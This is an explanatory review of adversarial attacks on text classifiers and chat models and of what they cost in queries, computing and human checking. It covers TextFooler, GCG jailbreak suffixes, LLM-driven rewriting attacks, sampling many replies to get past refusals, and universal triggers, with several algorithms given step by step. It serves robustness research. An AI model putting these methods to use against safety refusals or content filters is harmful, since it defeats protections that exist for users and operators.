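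Liu and colleagues want developers to run light robustness tests with every update. A static set works well for this if developers don't treat a good score as proof that the model is safe.

### Small samples and results that don't compare

The two 2025 position papers describe what happens when thorough testing is too expensive. They share four authors, so they don't independently confirm each other, although Schwinn and colleagues note that Rando and colleagues reached similar conclusions separately. Both deal mainly with jailbreaks, and much of the expense they describe is for computing. With its default settings, GCG runs the target model 256,000 times for each prompt, so automating the search can leave N just as hard to increase.

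Beyer and colleagues report that common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts and that researchers often use a fraction of them, sometimes as few as 40. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. With 25 successes out of 50, it widens to roughly 36% to 64%. With samples this small, an attack that scores 45% and another that scores 55% may be equally good. These intervals assume that future prompts will resemble the ones in the dataset, so the real uncertainty is larger.

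Using a small sample saves a team money but can cost other teams more. If two papers use different prompts, a third team has to rerun both methods to compare them. Papers often don't explain how they chose their prompts, which makes even rerunning the methods difficult.

Even with the same prompts, results aren't comparable if the set-ups differ. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with several reasonable configurations. With a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the chat format and the model's numerical precision. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. They also scored more than five million replies with two popular automatic judges, and for some attacks the success rate differed by up to 25 percentage points depending on the judge. Differences of this size could easily hide the effect of a defence.

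The same paper also gives arguments for small datasets. They let researchers with little money try ideas quickly, and 50 prompts are enough to demonstrate an attack that nearly always works. A well-chosen sample can also replace a much larger one. In one study of general ability, 100 selected questions gave a good estimate of a model's score on more than 15,000.

### Starting from scratch in Tibetan

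Most published attack sets are in English, so researchers working in other languages may have little to reuse. An English synonym list or typo generator is no help in a language with a different script. Beyer and colleagues add that dataset builders need to speak the dataset's language, and that automatic judges learn mostly from English text. For a low-resource language, the cost model therefore needs an extra term for the work that comes before the first example.

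Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, describe that work for Tibetan. They had already spent several years developing three automated attacks. One swaps syllables for others with similar embeddings, another takes substitutes from language models, and the third uses syllables that look alike. The researchers then built a test set, AdvTS, in four stages:

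1. They trained an older model, Tibetan-BERT, and three sizes of a newer one, CINO, to classify news titles by topic and sentences by sentiment.
2. They ran the three attacks on Tibetan-BERT.
3. They discarded any altered text whose edit distance from the original, meaning the number of single-character changes, was more than a tenth of the text's length. Three annotators then scored each remaining text from 1 to 5 for how acceptable the change was. A text entered the set only if all three gave it 4 or 5.
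4. They tested the CINO models on the finished set.

The people in this procedure check examples instead of writing them. The guidelines for the two passing scores mention five seconds of careful looking or thinking. If every judgement took five seconds, three annotators would need a little over four hours in total to check 1,000 candidates, compared with 333 hours to write 1,000 examples at Redwood's pace. Real checking surely takes longer, and the paper doesn't report the annotators' hours. The estimate also leaves out the years spent on the attacks.

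The three CINO models scored between 55.7% and 57.3% on AdvTS, with the largest model slightly ahead. Cao and colleagues don't give the models' accuracy on the unaltered texts alongside these scores, so it is unclear how much of the error the attacks caused. The examples were also made for Tibetan-BERT, so the CINO scores measure how well the attacks transfer and may well overstate those models' robustness.

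Cao and colleagues expect that some of the old examples will not fool new models, so they propose repeating the four stages whenever a new model, dataset or attack appears. Each repetition reuses the software and the attacks, but Tibetan readers have to check the new examples.

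## Does automated search for each example remove the cost?

If a program searches for a new perturbation for each input, people don't have to think one up. The minutes per example, t in the cost model above, then become computing time, which is short for a small classifier but not always for a large language model. People still have to check what the search returns, and the more they reject, the less labour the search saves.

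### Swapping words with TextFooler

TextFooler, one of the four algorithms that competed with crowdworkers on film reviews, needs only black-box access, though the target must return probabilities. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe the search, which goes as follows:

1. Rank the words. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion alone flips the label, add the rise in the new label's probability. Leave out words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
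2. Collect substitutes. For the top-ranked word, take up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own, meaning that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The embeddings come from a set that places synonyms close together.
3. Filter them. Discard any substitute that is a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the text, and discard it if a separate model that compares whole sentences finds the new text too unlike the original.
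4. Query the target with every version that is left.
5. If any version flips the label, stop and return the one most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and go back to step 2 with the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words. It never revisits a substitution, so the number of queries grows roughly in line with the length of the text. These are the results against BERT:

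| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 166 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 357 |
| Sentiment, business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 827 |
| Sentiment, long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 4,403 |

That is between five and eight queries per word. Attacking an older and simpler network took only 524 queries per long film review and reduced its accuracy to zero. Stronger targets therefore require more work from automated attacks, as they do from human writers, but the extra work takes machine time.

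The genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered copies of the text. In each generation it favours the copies that come closest to fooling the model, combines pairs of them by taking some words from each, and makes further random substitutions. SememePSO takes its substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into small units called sememes. It treats each altered text as a particle in a swarm and moves it towards both the best version on its own path and the best one in the whole swarm. These methods can find substitutions that work only in combination, which TextFooler can miss because it settles on one substitution at a time. Searching for combinations takes more queries. In the film-review comparison, the genetic algorithm needed about seven times as many per valid flip as TextFooler, and SememePSO needed more than 270 times as many.

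*Is BERT Really Robust?* prompted many variations on its attack. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% for one of them, but acknowledges that some of the substituted words are not synonyms of the originals and that querying the target model for each word slows the attack down.

### When queries are scarce

Sending hundreds of queries is easy when the target runs on the attacker's own computer, but harder against a commercial service. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) suggests making it harder still by temporarily blocking queries that are too similar.

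Three attacks on short film reviews were tested against BERT and four similar classifiers. BERTAttack, which takes its substitutes from a language model, needed 85 to 135 queries on average and caused errors on 80% to 100% of the reviews. An attack that inserts typos needed 339 to 381 queries and succeeded on 50% to 90%. ChecklistAttack, which uses a short, fixed list of replacements, needed about two queries but succeeded on only 10% to 40%. The success rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests a small sample or heavy rounding, so the differences between the five classifiers may not mean much.

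*Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models* (Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul, 2021) limited each attack to 20 candidate texts per input. If every deletion counted towards such a limit, TextFooler would reach it by ranking the words of a 20-word sentence. The paper's own method prepares the 20 candidates without querying the target. A small language model trained on the task picks out the important words, and filters keep the most fluent substitutions that stay close to the original.

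TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on a natural language inference task by an average of 1.2 percentage points across all the candidates, and the new method lowered it by 21.1. Chauhan and colleagues describe the difference as more than 15-fold. But an attacker needs only one of the 20 candidates to work, and by that measure the drops were 26.6 and 56.7 points, a difference of a little over twofold. On sentences from film reviews, those drops were 5.5 and 23.6 points.

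Some of the candidates are also doubtful. "This is so bad" became "This is so wicked", which a reader might take as praise. In a passage about American football, a "rusher" became a "shredder" and "receptions" became "receipts".

### Following the gradient: HotFlip and GCG

With white-box access, a calculation can replace much of the trial and error. HotFlip used this idea in 2017 to change single characters, and it works for tokens too. Let a be the token now at some position, b a possible replacement, and e_a and e_b their embeddings. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimated effect of the swap is

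change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g.

This first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its present rate all the way from a to b. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with e_a = (1, 2) and g = (0.5, −1). A replacement at (2, 1) differs from e_a by (1, −1), so the estimated change in loss is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, an increase. For a replacement at (0, 2), the estimated change is −0.5, a decrease. The calculation only covers real tokens, so the attacker never has to round a made-up vector to the nearest one.

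Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives an estimate of the effect of every possible token swap at every position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is 640,000 estimates. But the estimates are linear and tokens lie far apart in the embedding space, so a swap that looks good on the estimate may be useless.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist. A harmless use would be to add a 20-token suffix to a positive film review so that a chat model, when asked for the sentiment, answers "negative". The loss is then

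L = −log P("negative" | instruction, review, suffix),

and the attacker wants to make it as small as possible. Each step goes like this:

1. Calculate the gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, list the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
3. Create 512 candidate suffixes, each with one randomly chosen swap from these lists.
4. Run the model on all 512 and calculate their actual losses.
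5. Keep the best candidate as the starting point for the next step.

At the standard setting of 500 steps, the model evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates to produce one short suffix. The suffix is usually gibberish. That makes validity easy to judge in this example, since gibberish after a review doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, but it also makes the attack easy to spot.

These are the published counts side by side:

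| Attack | Model runs per example |
|---|---|
| ChecklistAttack | about 2 |
| People swapping words | 10.9 |
| BERTAttack | 85 to 135 |
| TextFooler | 166 to 4,403 |
| Typo attack | 339 to 381 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 140,956 |
| GCG | 256,000 |

The texts and targets differ, and some of these counts are per valid flip, so only the large gaps are informative. The table also understates how much computation GCG needs, because its targets are much larger models. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that one GCG step takes as much arithmetic as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens each, so 500 steps take as much as 46,000 replies, or 11.8 million tokens. A common approximation is two operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations for a model with 8 billion parameters.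 TextFooler's 1,134 queries on a long film review, against a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, take about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations. GCG therefore makes about 226 times as many model runs but does roughly 3,500 times as much arithmetic.

### Most machine-made examples fail a strict check

The AdvGLUE benchmark shows how much checking an automated search can leave for people. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combined 14 sources of adversarial text, including TextFooler, SememePSO and human-written collections. The benchmark has five tasks covering sentiment, duplicate questions and natural language inference. The automated attacks targeted three surrogate models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.

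An automatic filter kept an example only if it also fooled the other two surrogates. It rejected word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words, and for sentence-level attacks it kept the versions with the highest similarity scores. Human annotators then judged the labels, and at least four of five chose the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. Wang and colleagues say the others either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well.

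If five people judged every candidate, it took about 50 votes to find each example that passed. The finished test set has 4,978 examples, of which 4,231 came from automated attacks. The average score of ELECTRA, a language model from the same period, fell from 93.2 on the ordinary tests to 41.7 on this set.

The 10% pass rate is far below the film-review comparison, where raters accepted 82% to 93% of the algorithms' flips. One likely reason is that changing a few words more often alters the verdict of a single sentence than that of a 200-word review. Four votes out of five is also a demanding standard. The automatic filter may also have favoured invalid examples by selecting those that fool several models, because an edit that really changes the correct label should change the answer of every good classifier.

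Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argue that the usual attack success rates are exaggerated. They ran TextFooler, BAE and three other attacks on 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted an attack as a success only if the model erred, the attack left the correct label unchanged, and a separate detector didn't recognise the text as an attack. By this measure, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on a natural language inference task was 6%, compared with 94.9% by the ordinary measure.

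Invalid examples explain only part of that drop. The researchers had trained the detector on TextFooler's own output, so it was unusually well suited to catching that attack. They also report that, on the inference task, three of the five attacks changed the correct label 40% of the time on average, and BAE did so more often. On news topics, the average ranged from 11% to 32%. If TextFooler changed the label 40% of the time, removing those cases would lower a 95% success rate to between 55% and 60%, and the detector would account for the rest of the drop.

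Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of recruiting annotators to judge whether the correct label had changed. They used 100 examples per task and estimated GPT-4's error rate at 10% to 20%. That may be accurate enough to compare attacks that differ as widely as these, but not to certify individual examples for a benchmark.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, try to control validity through the attack itself. Their toolkit, RobTest, divides robustness into dimensions based on a model's capabilities and assigns a suitable attack algorithm to each. It uses the degree of perturbation, or how heavily the attack alters the text, to control validity, presumably because a lightly altered text is more likely to keep its label. This is true on average and takes no human time, but deleting "not" alters a text only lightly and can reverse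 its label. AdvGLUE had a similar safeguard, a 15% limit on changed words, but Wang and colleagues still needed annotators.

### Having language models rewrite each input

The word-swapping attacks above rely on the target's probabilities, which many chat models don't provide. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks that need only the predicted label, because a language model does the searching.

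In Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec), one language model explains why the target assigned its label, turns that explanation into instructions for changing the text, rewrites the text, and scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the target still answers correctly or the score is too low, DyDec revises the instructions and tries again, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor (StaDec) skips the explanation and the tailored instructions. It gives the rewriting model the same instructions each time, along with a note on whether the last attempt worked.

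The researchers attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both older than today's leading models, and used each model to attack itself. These are the success rates:

| Task | DyDec, GPT-4o | StaDec, GPT-4o | DyDec, Llama | StaDec, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |
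| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |

On GPT-4o, DyDec cost an average of 7 cents per input and StaDec 1.5 cents. At those rates, a thousand inputs would cost $70 with DyDec or $15 with StaDec, while each valid example in the crowdworker study cost roughly $11. On fake news, StaDec did nearly as well as DyDec for about a fifth of the price.

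The comparison overstates how well the automated methods performed, because a similarity score determined which rewrites counted. When Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewrites, they noticed that many were milder than the originals. The published instructions for one offensive post are to remove the offensive language and make the post respectful. If the rewriting model follows them, the target model is correct to classify the result as inoffensive, so the success rates of over 90% on these posts are hard to interpret.

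The other tasks have the same weakness. Rewritten spam often had placeholders in place of links and phone numbers, though a real spammer could put them back. In one fake news example, the rewrite changed a claim that a politician was "responsible for" a loan guarantee to say that he "supported" it, which may be true. StaDec's lead over DyDec on spam with Llama is also suspect, because many of its successes were short fragments of the original that Llama still scored as highly similar to it.

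DyDec's successful examples also fooled models that weren't used to make them, at rates from 68% to 100%. The models may share weaknesses, but it may also be that some messages no longer read as spam, and those should get past every spam filter.

### Attacking without any queries

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) runs the search without querying the target. In the target's place it uses a surrogate: GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with one extra layer of about 1,000 trainable parameters. That layer is trained on a different dataset from the target's, but for the same task. Q-FAKER keeps the first half of a text and writes a new second half, one token at a time. For each token, it calculates the gradient of the surrogate's error, shifts GPT-2's internal state in the direction that increases the error, and samples the next token from the resulting probabilities. The attacker submits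 only the finished text to the target, once.

Against BERT classifiers, Q-Faker worked on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two datasets for detecting sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. Six other attacks, each limited to ten queries, succeeded 0% to 10% of the time. TextFooler can barely work under that limit, because ten queries aren't enough to rank the words of an average text in any of the four datasets. The result shows that Q-Faker can work where query-based attacks can't, but not that it is the stronger attack.

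Four people checked 50 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets. They correctly classified 82% of the altered sensitive-information texts and 84% of the originals. For spam, the figures were 94% and 97%. The changes mostly preserved the labels but sometimes lost details. For example, one original sentence places two people in "enrons office of the chairman", while the altered version places them only in "the same enrons group". Ratings for preserving meaning averaged 3.8 out of 5, just under the threshold of 4 that Morris and colleagues used.

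Q-Faker saves queries through preparation. The attacker has to know the target's task and have labelled data for it, about 200,000 examples in this study. A rival method, CT-GAT, requires far more preparation because it trains a model with 406 million parameters on 1.5 million adversarial examples.

### Optimising less and sampling more

GCG puts nearly all its computing into the suffix. The single reply it generates at the end takes less than 0.01% of the total. Beyer, Scholten and their co-authors asked whether an attacker would do better to stop optimising sooner and generate more replies. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If one reply in 50 contains the intended error, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is

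1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ,

which is 2% for one reply, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100.

The team tested five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each attack tried to get an answer that the model should have refused to give. Sampling more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computing, or matched the original attacks with as little as a hundredth of the computing. Matching them with the least computing usually took 100 to 200 sampled replies per prompt.

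This is partly because optimisation often achieves little. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as the search went on. Sampling more replies per prompt also changed which models looked robust. With one reply per prompt, Gemma 3 1B resisted GCG better than Llama 3.1 8B, but with 50 replies it did worse.

This saving doesn't apply to a classifier that always gives the same label to the same text. Each sampled reply also needs its own verdict. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 87% chance of reporting at least one false success among 200 acceptable replies. Beyer and colleagues used a judge designed to give few false alarms and compared some of its verdicts with human labels, but anyone using the method with a cheaper judge could easily report successes that never happened.

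### The work that stays with people

Running TextFooler or GCG on another thousand texts takes no new ideas and hardly any attention, so automation has largely removed the labour of finding the change. The labour of checking depends on how much of the output is bad. If k people each spend c seconds on every candidate, and a share v of the candidates passes, then

human time per valid example = k × c / v.

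If each vote takes ten seconds, AdvGLUE's five votes and 10% pass rate mean a little over eight minutes of checking for each valid example. At 24 seconds per vote, it would be 20 minutes, as long as Redwood's writers took to produce an example by hand, although other people also had to check those examples. With three votes of ten seconds each and an 80% pass rate, checking would take less than 40 seconds per valid example. For anyone who needs reliable labels, a search that produces fewer invalid examples may therefore save more labour than a faster one.

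Language models can take over the checking, as they do in DyDec, but then their mistakes affect the success rate. A sensible compromise is to let a model reject the obvious failures and have people check a random sample of the rest. This gives an estimate of the error rate without people having to read every text, but it won't make every label in the test set right.

People also still design the attacks. They chose TextFooler's similarity thresholds, wrote DyDec's prompts and picked the replies that GCG aims for. These designs can become outdated quickly. PromptAttack fooled GPT-3.5 on more than 40% of inputs in 2023, but when Sultana and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, its success rate never exceeded 1.2%. Newer models may not fully explain the drop, because the tasks were different and the researchers had deliberately chosen texts that the models classified well. Still, somebody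 had to invent a new method to attack the models successfully on those tasks. AI agents have started to do some of this design work by improving GCG.

The attacker would need to run a new search for every new text, unless they optimised one suffix for many inputs at once. This would be true even if checking took no effort and the method never became outdated.

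## Can one perturbation work on many inputs?

Neither automated search nor the reuse of old examples can reduce N, the number of inputs that each need a perturbation. A universal attack can, because the attacker searches once and applies the same perturbation to every input. If the search costs S and the perturbation works on a share u of N inputs, then

cost per success = S / (u × N).

If S is $3 and u is 40%, each success costs 75 cents with 10 inputs and less than a cent with 1,000. The formula leaves out the cost of querying the model on each input to check whether the attack worked, but each query costs far less than a search.

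The idea came from image recognition. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with showing in 2017 that adding the same small perturbation v to every image x changes a neural network's prediction on most of them, i.e. f(x + v) ≠ f(x). Researchers can't add a fixed v to a sentence, though, and a word swap made for one review is useless if the next review doesn't contain the word. Besides shifting the whole table of embeddings, they have tried rules for rewriting any text they fit and extra words inserted into every text.

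### Rewriting rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published the rule-based approach in 2018. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, summarise how it works:

1. For each sentence the model gets right, a program generates paraphrases until one changes the prediction or they drift too far from the original meaning.
2. The program turns each successful paraphrase into candidate rules, such as replacing "what" with "which" before a noun.
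3. It discards rules that change the meaning, then picks a set that fools the model on many sentences with little overlap.
4. A person reads the remaining rules and keeps those that expose real bugs.

The reviewer reads a list of rules instead of thousands of altered sentences, so the amount of checking no longer grows with the number of examples. Some risk remains, because a rule that replaces "What" with "Which" works for "What colour is the car?" but turns "What nonsense!" into "Which nonsense!" Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that a rule-based attack can be applied only to inputs that fit one of the rules.

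### Searching for a trigger

Wallace and colleagues' own method puts the same short trigger in front of any text. Let s be the trigger, [s; x] the text x with the trigger in front, ỹ the wrong label the attacker wants, and L the model's loss for that label. The best trigger is

s* = argmin over s of E[L(ỹ, f([s; x]))],

where E is the average over texts x from the dataset. A sample-specific attack would minimise the same loss for a single x.

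The search replaces one token at a time. It estimates the effect of each swap as HotFlip does, but averages the gradient over a batch of texts so that the trigger works on many inputs. Suppose one swap would change the loss on three reviews by −2.0, +1.5 and +0.2, and another would change it by −0.5 on each. An attacker targeting only the first review would choose the first swap, but the universal search chooses the second because its average change is −0.5, compared with −0.1 for the first.

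The full procedure is:

1. Choose the trigger's length and fill it with a placeholder, such as "the the the".
2. Put it in front of every text in a batch and calculate the average gradient at each position.
3. List the tokens with the lowest estimated loss for each position, for example the top 20.
4. Work through the positions from left to right, run the model with the listed tokens, and keep the triggers with the lowest actual loss.
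5. Repeat with further batches until the trigger stops improving.

GCG later used the same kind of shortlist against chat models. The attacker needs white-box access during the search but no access afterwards, and can give the finished trigger to people who know nothing about machine learning.

For sentiment, the researchers barred the search from using a list of opinion words, since it could otherwise put "amazing" in front of every negative review. A three-word trigger lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another lowered it on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive reviews, a single word lowered accuracy to 46% and ten words lowered it to 13%.

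A single word was enough to fool natural language inference models when placed in front of the hypothesis, the statement that the model must compare with a given premise. The five best words lowered accuracy on entailment examples, where the hypothesis follows from the premise, by an average of 89 to 90 percentage points on three models. With the word "nobody", accuracy on these examples fell from about 90% to 0.5% or less. Reasonably reading "nobody" as a negation can't explain the whole effect, because "championship" also reduced accuracy to below 1%.

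### What the triggers revealed about the data

Wallace and colleagues traced the inference results to the way people had written the dataset, SNLI. Some words occur much more often in hypotheses with one label than with the others, and researchers call such accidental clues artefacts. A standard measure of the link between a word and a label is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))].

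The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance. "Nobody" had the highest PMI of any word with the contradiction label.

Triggers can also be chosen without a search, by taking the words with the highest PMI. Three of these words, placed in front of entailment hypotheses, lowered one model's accuracy to between 1.5% and 3.8%. An attacker who has the training data can therefore find a highly effective trigger by counting words, without using gradients or querying the model.

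Accuracy on contradiction examples fell much less, by 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this because it can't repeat the words of every premise.

Artefacts explained less of the triggers' success in reading comprehension, where the model picks an answer out of a paragraph. The trigger contained a wrong answer, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where", surrounded by words the search had chosen. The model gave exactly that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. Surrounding the wrong answer with high-PMI words instead did only slightly better than adding the answer alone. But when the researchers cut each question down to only the word "where", the trigger worked every time. The model was picking text that resembled a place and making too little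 use of the rest of the question.

When a tester searches for an attack on a single input, a failed search teaches them little, and a successful one may reveal only a quirk of that text. A trigger that works across a dataset points to a pattern in the model's behavior, which its developers can investigate and perhaps correct in the training data.

### Triggers that read like English

The obvious objection to these triggers is that they are gibberish and easy to catch. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that the words of one sentiment trigger occurred 14 times on average in the training data, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews. A simple frequency filter would detect such a trigger.

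Their remedy is to search through the inputs of a text generator instead of through words. The generator turns a list of random numbers, n, into an ordinary-looking phrase. Each step moves n in the direction that increases the classifier's loss on the correct label:

n ← Π[n + η ∇ₙ L],

where η sets the size of the step. The operation Π pulls n back if it strays too far from its starting point, because unusual numbers make the generator produce nonsense. The researchers ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 random starting points, then chose the phrase with the best balance between low classifier accuracy and fluency. These are the classifiers' accuracies with eight-word triggers:

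| Examples | No trigger | Gradient search over words | Natural trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Negative reviews | 82.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral | 86.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Contradiction | 79.8% | 23.0% | 26.8% |

The natural triggers were slightly weaker but noticeably more readable. When raters compared one trigger of each kind, they chose the natural one as more natural 78% of the time and the older one 11% of the time. A careful reader would still notice many of the natural triggers, though. When raters saw whole texts one by one, they judged 44% of those with natural triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for unaltered text.

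A fluent trigger can also change the correct label because it makes a claim, a problem that gibberish mostly avoids. The trigger that reduced entailment accuracy to zero describes some women taking a photo. Placed before a hypothesis about something else, it adds a statement that the premise may not support, so "entailment" may no longer be the right answer. The raters judged only naturalness, so the published accuracies don't show how often this happened.

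The problem is worse in the May 2026 project by Arockiaraj and colleagues, who kept Wallace and colleagues' search and added two filters. One allows only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The other penalises triggers to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. Accuracy fell from 91% to as low as 4% on positive reviews, and from 89% to 12% on negative ones. But the search could use opinion words, and the triggers for positive reviews are insults. A review that opens by calling the film garbage and then praises it is at best mixed. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of the positive reviews was enough to lower accuracy to 38%.

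More natural triggers therefore take more work to check. A meaningless trigger needs checking only once, because it leaves the correct label of every input unchanged. When a trigger has meaning, its effect on the correct label depends on the text it is added to, so someone has to check at least a sample of the results, or all of them for a benchmark.

### Finding a trigger without data

A search for a universal perturbation needs example texts to average over. For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues' method used 3,000 samples per class, or 9,000 in all. Singla and colleagues argue that attackers rarely have such data, and their method, MINIMAL, extracts a substitute from the model itself.

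MINIMAL starts with the word "the" repeated several times and replaces tokens to maximize the model's confidence that the text belongs to a particular class. The result is called a class impression. Impressions for positive reviews are strings of enthusiastic words, while those for natural language inference are unreadable. MINIMAL generates 300 to 400 impressions by varying the starting words and the length, then runs the usual trigger search on them as if they were real texts.

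The triggers made without data did about as well as those made from real data. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 93.6% to 9.6% with either method. On negative reviews, it fell from 80.3% to 8.1% without data and 7.9% with data. A single word, which both methods produced, lowered entailment accuracy from about 91% to 0.06%.

The inference result is the most convincing of the three. The trigger for positive reviews contains the word "useless" twice, even though the researchers say they removed such words from the vocabulary, and the trigger made from real data has the same problem. On the third task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, the paper's text reports drops of more than 70% for both classes, but its results show smaller drops, from 95% to 45% for one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% for the other.

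MINIMAL saves the attacker from collecting labelled texts, which can be a lot of work. Q-Faker, which avoids queries during its search, needed about 200,000 labelled examples. But MINIMAL still needs gradients. The MINIMAL paper's example of a realistic target is Google's sentiment service, which returns only scores, so an attacker would have to make the trigger on another model and hope that it transfers.

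### One suffix or 180 searches

Most of these studies compare universal attacks with each other. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) compares a universal attack with a separate search for each text, using the same algorithm for both. The target is Jev, TypeSafe's commercial model. A developer gives Jev a text and a question with fixed answer options, and Jev returns a probability for each option without generating any text. Each answer takes roughly 0.3 seconds, and a million input tokens cost around four cents, so running thousands of queries is practical.

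The October 2026 study uses nine public datasets, each with one yes-or-no question, such as whether a news text is about sports. The correct answer to every attacked text is "yes", and Jev gives it at least 80% probability. The attacker adds a suffix of at most 32 tokens and tries to turn the answer into "no". The search is black-box and works like this:

1. Start from a short hand-written phrase, the seed.
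2. Make 64 variants by swapping, adding, deleting or moving words. New words come mostly from a list of about 110.
3. Query Jev with each variant and record the probability of "no".
4. Keep the 16 best suffixes, with a small penalty for length, and make the next variants from them.
5. When a suffix seems to flip the answer, query it three more times, and accept it if at least two of the three confirm the flip.

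The repeat queries are necessary because Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. To find a universal suffix, the search scores each candidate by the average probability of "no" over ten training documents instead of one.

The researchers avoided checking the altered texts one by one by banning words related to each task's question. For example, a suffix for the sports question can't contain "team" or "league". Adding words unrelated to sport can't stop a sports report from being about sport. This argument works for topics but not for opinions, because a suffix can change the sentiment of a review without naming its subject, so Liu and colleagues left a film-review dataset out of their totals.

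The search for individual documents had up to 2,000 queries for each of 180 texts and flipped 58 of them, or 32%. One universal suffix per dataset flipped 114 of 264 documents that had played no part in the search, or 43%. A harmless note of similar form flipped none. The totals hide large differences between datasets:

| Question about the text | Per-document search | Universal suffix | Candidates tried for the universal suffix |
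|---|---|---|---|
| Does the question ask about people? | 65% | 57% | 2,003 |
| Is the news text about sports? | 30% | 10% | 5,000 |
| Is the encyclopedia text about a company? | 5% | 63% | 3,217 |
| Is the online question about sports? | 45% | 33% | 3,745 |
| Is the patent about chemistry or metallurgy? | 30% | 67% | 3,477 |
| Is the abstract about computer science? | 40% | 10% | 5,000 |
| Is the forum post about space? | 55% | 42% | 2,969 |
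| Does the court case concern a ban on torture and degrading treatment? | 15% | 57% | 3,034 |
| Is the full paper about computer science? | 5% | 50% | 4,782 |

The universal suffix did better on four datasets and worse on five. It is odd that it ever did better, because the best suffix for a particular document must be at least as good for that document as any suffix chosen for a group:

max over s of P(no | x, s) ≥ P(no | x, s*).

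Wherever the universal suffix succeeded more often than the individual searches, those searches must have missed suffixes that work. They had far fewer queries, and Liu and colleagues report that the number of successes was still rising when the budget ran out. On the encyclopedia texts, a tester who ran only individual searches would have concluded that 5% of the documents were vulnerable, although a single suffix flipped 63% of a comparable sample. A weak sample-specific attack can therefore make a model look robust when it isn't.

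The two success rates also use slightly different criteria. The universal suffix had to flip a document in most of ten queries. The researchers queried each of the 58 successes from the individual searches ten more times, and 50 flipped at least six times. Counting only those 50 lowers the individual searches' success rate from 32% to 28%, which widens the gap.

### When the universal search pays for itself

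A universal search with up to 5,000 candidates, each tested on ten documents, can take 50,000 queries. An individual search can take 2,000. The two approaches therefore use equal budgets at

N* = (5,000 × 10) / 2,000 = 25 documents.

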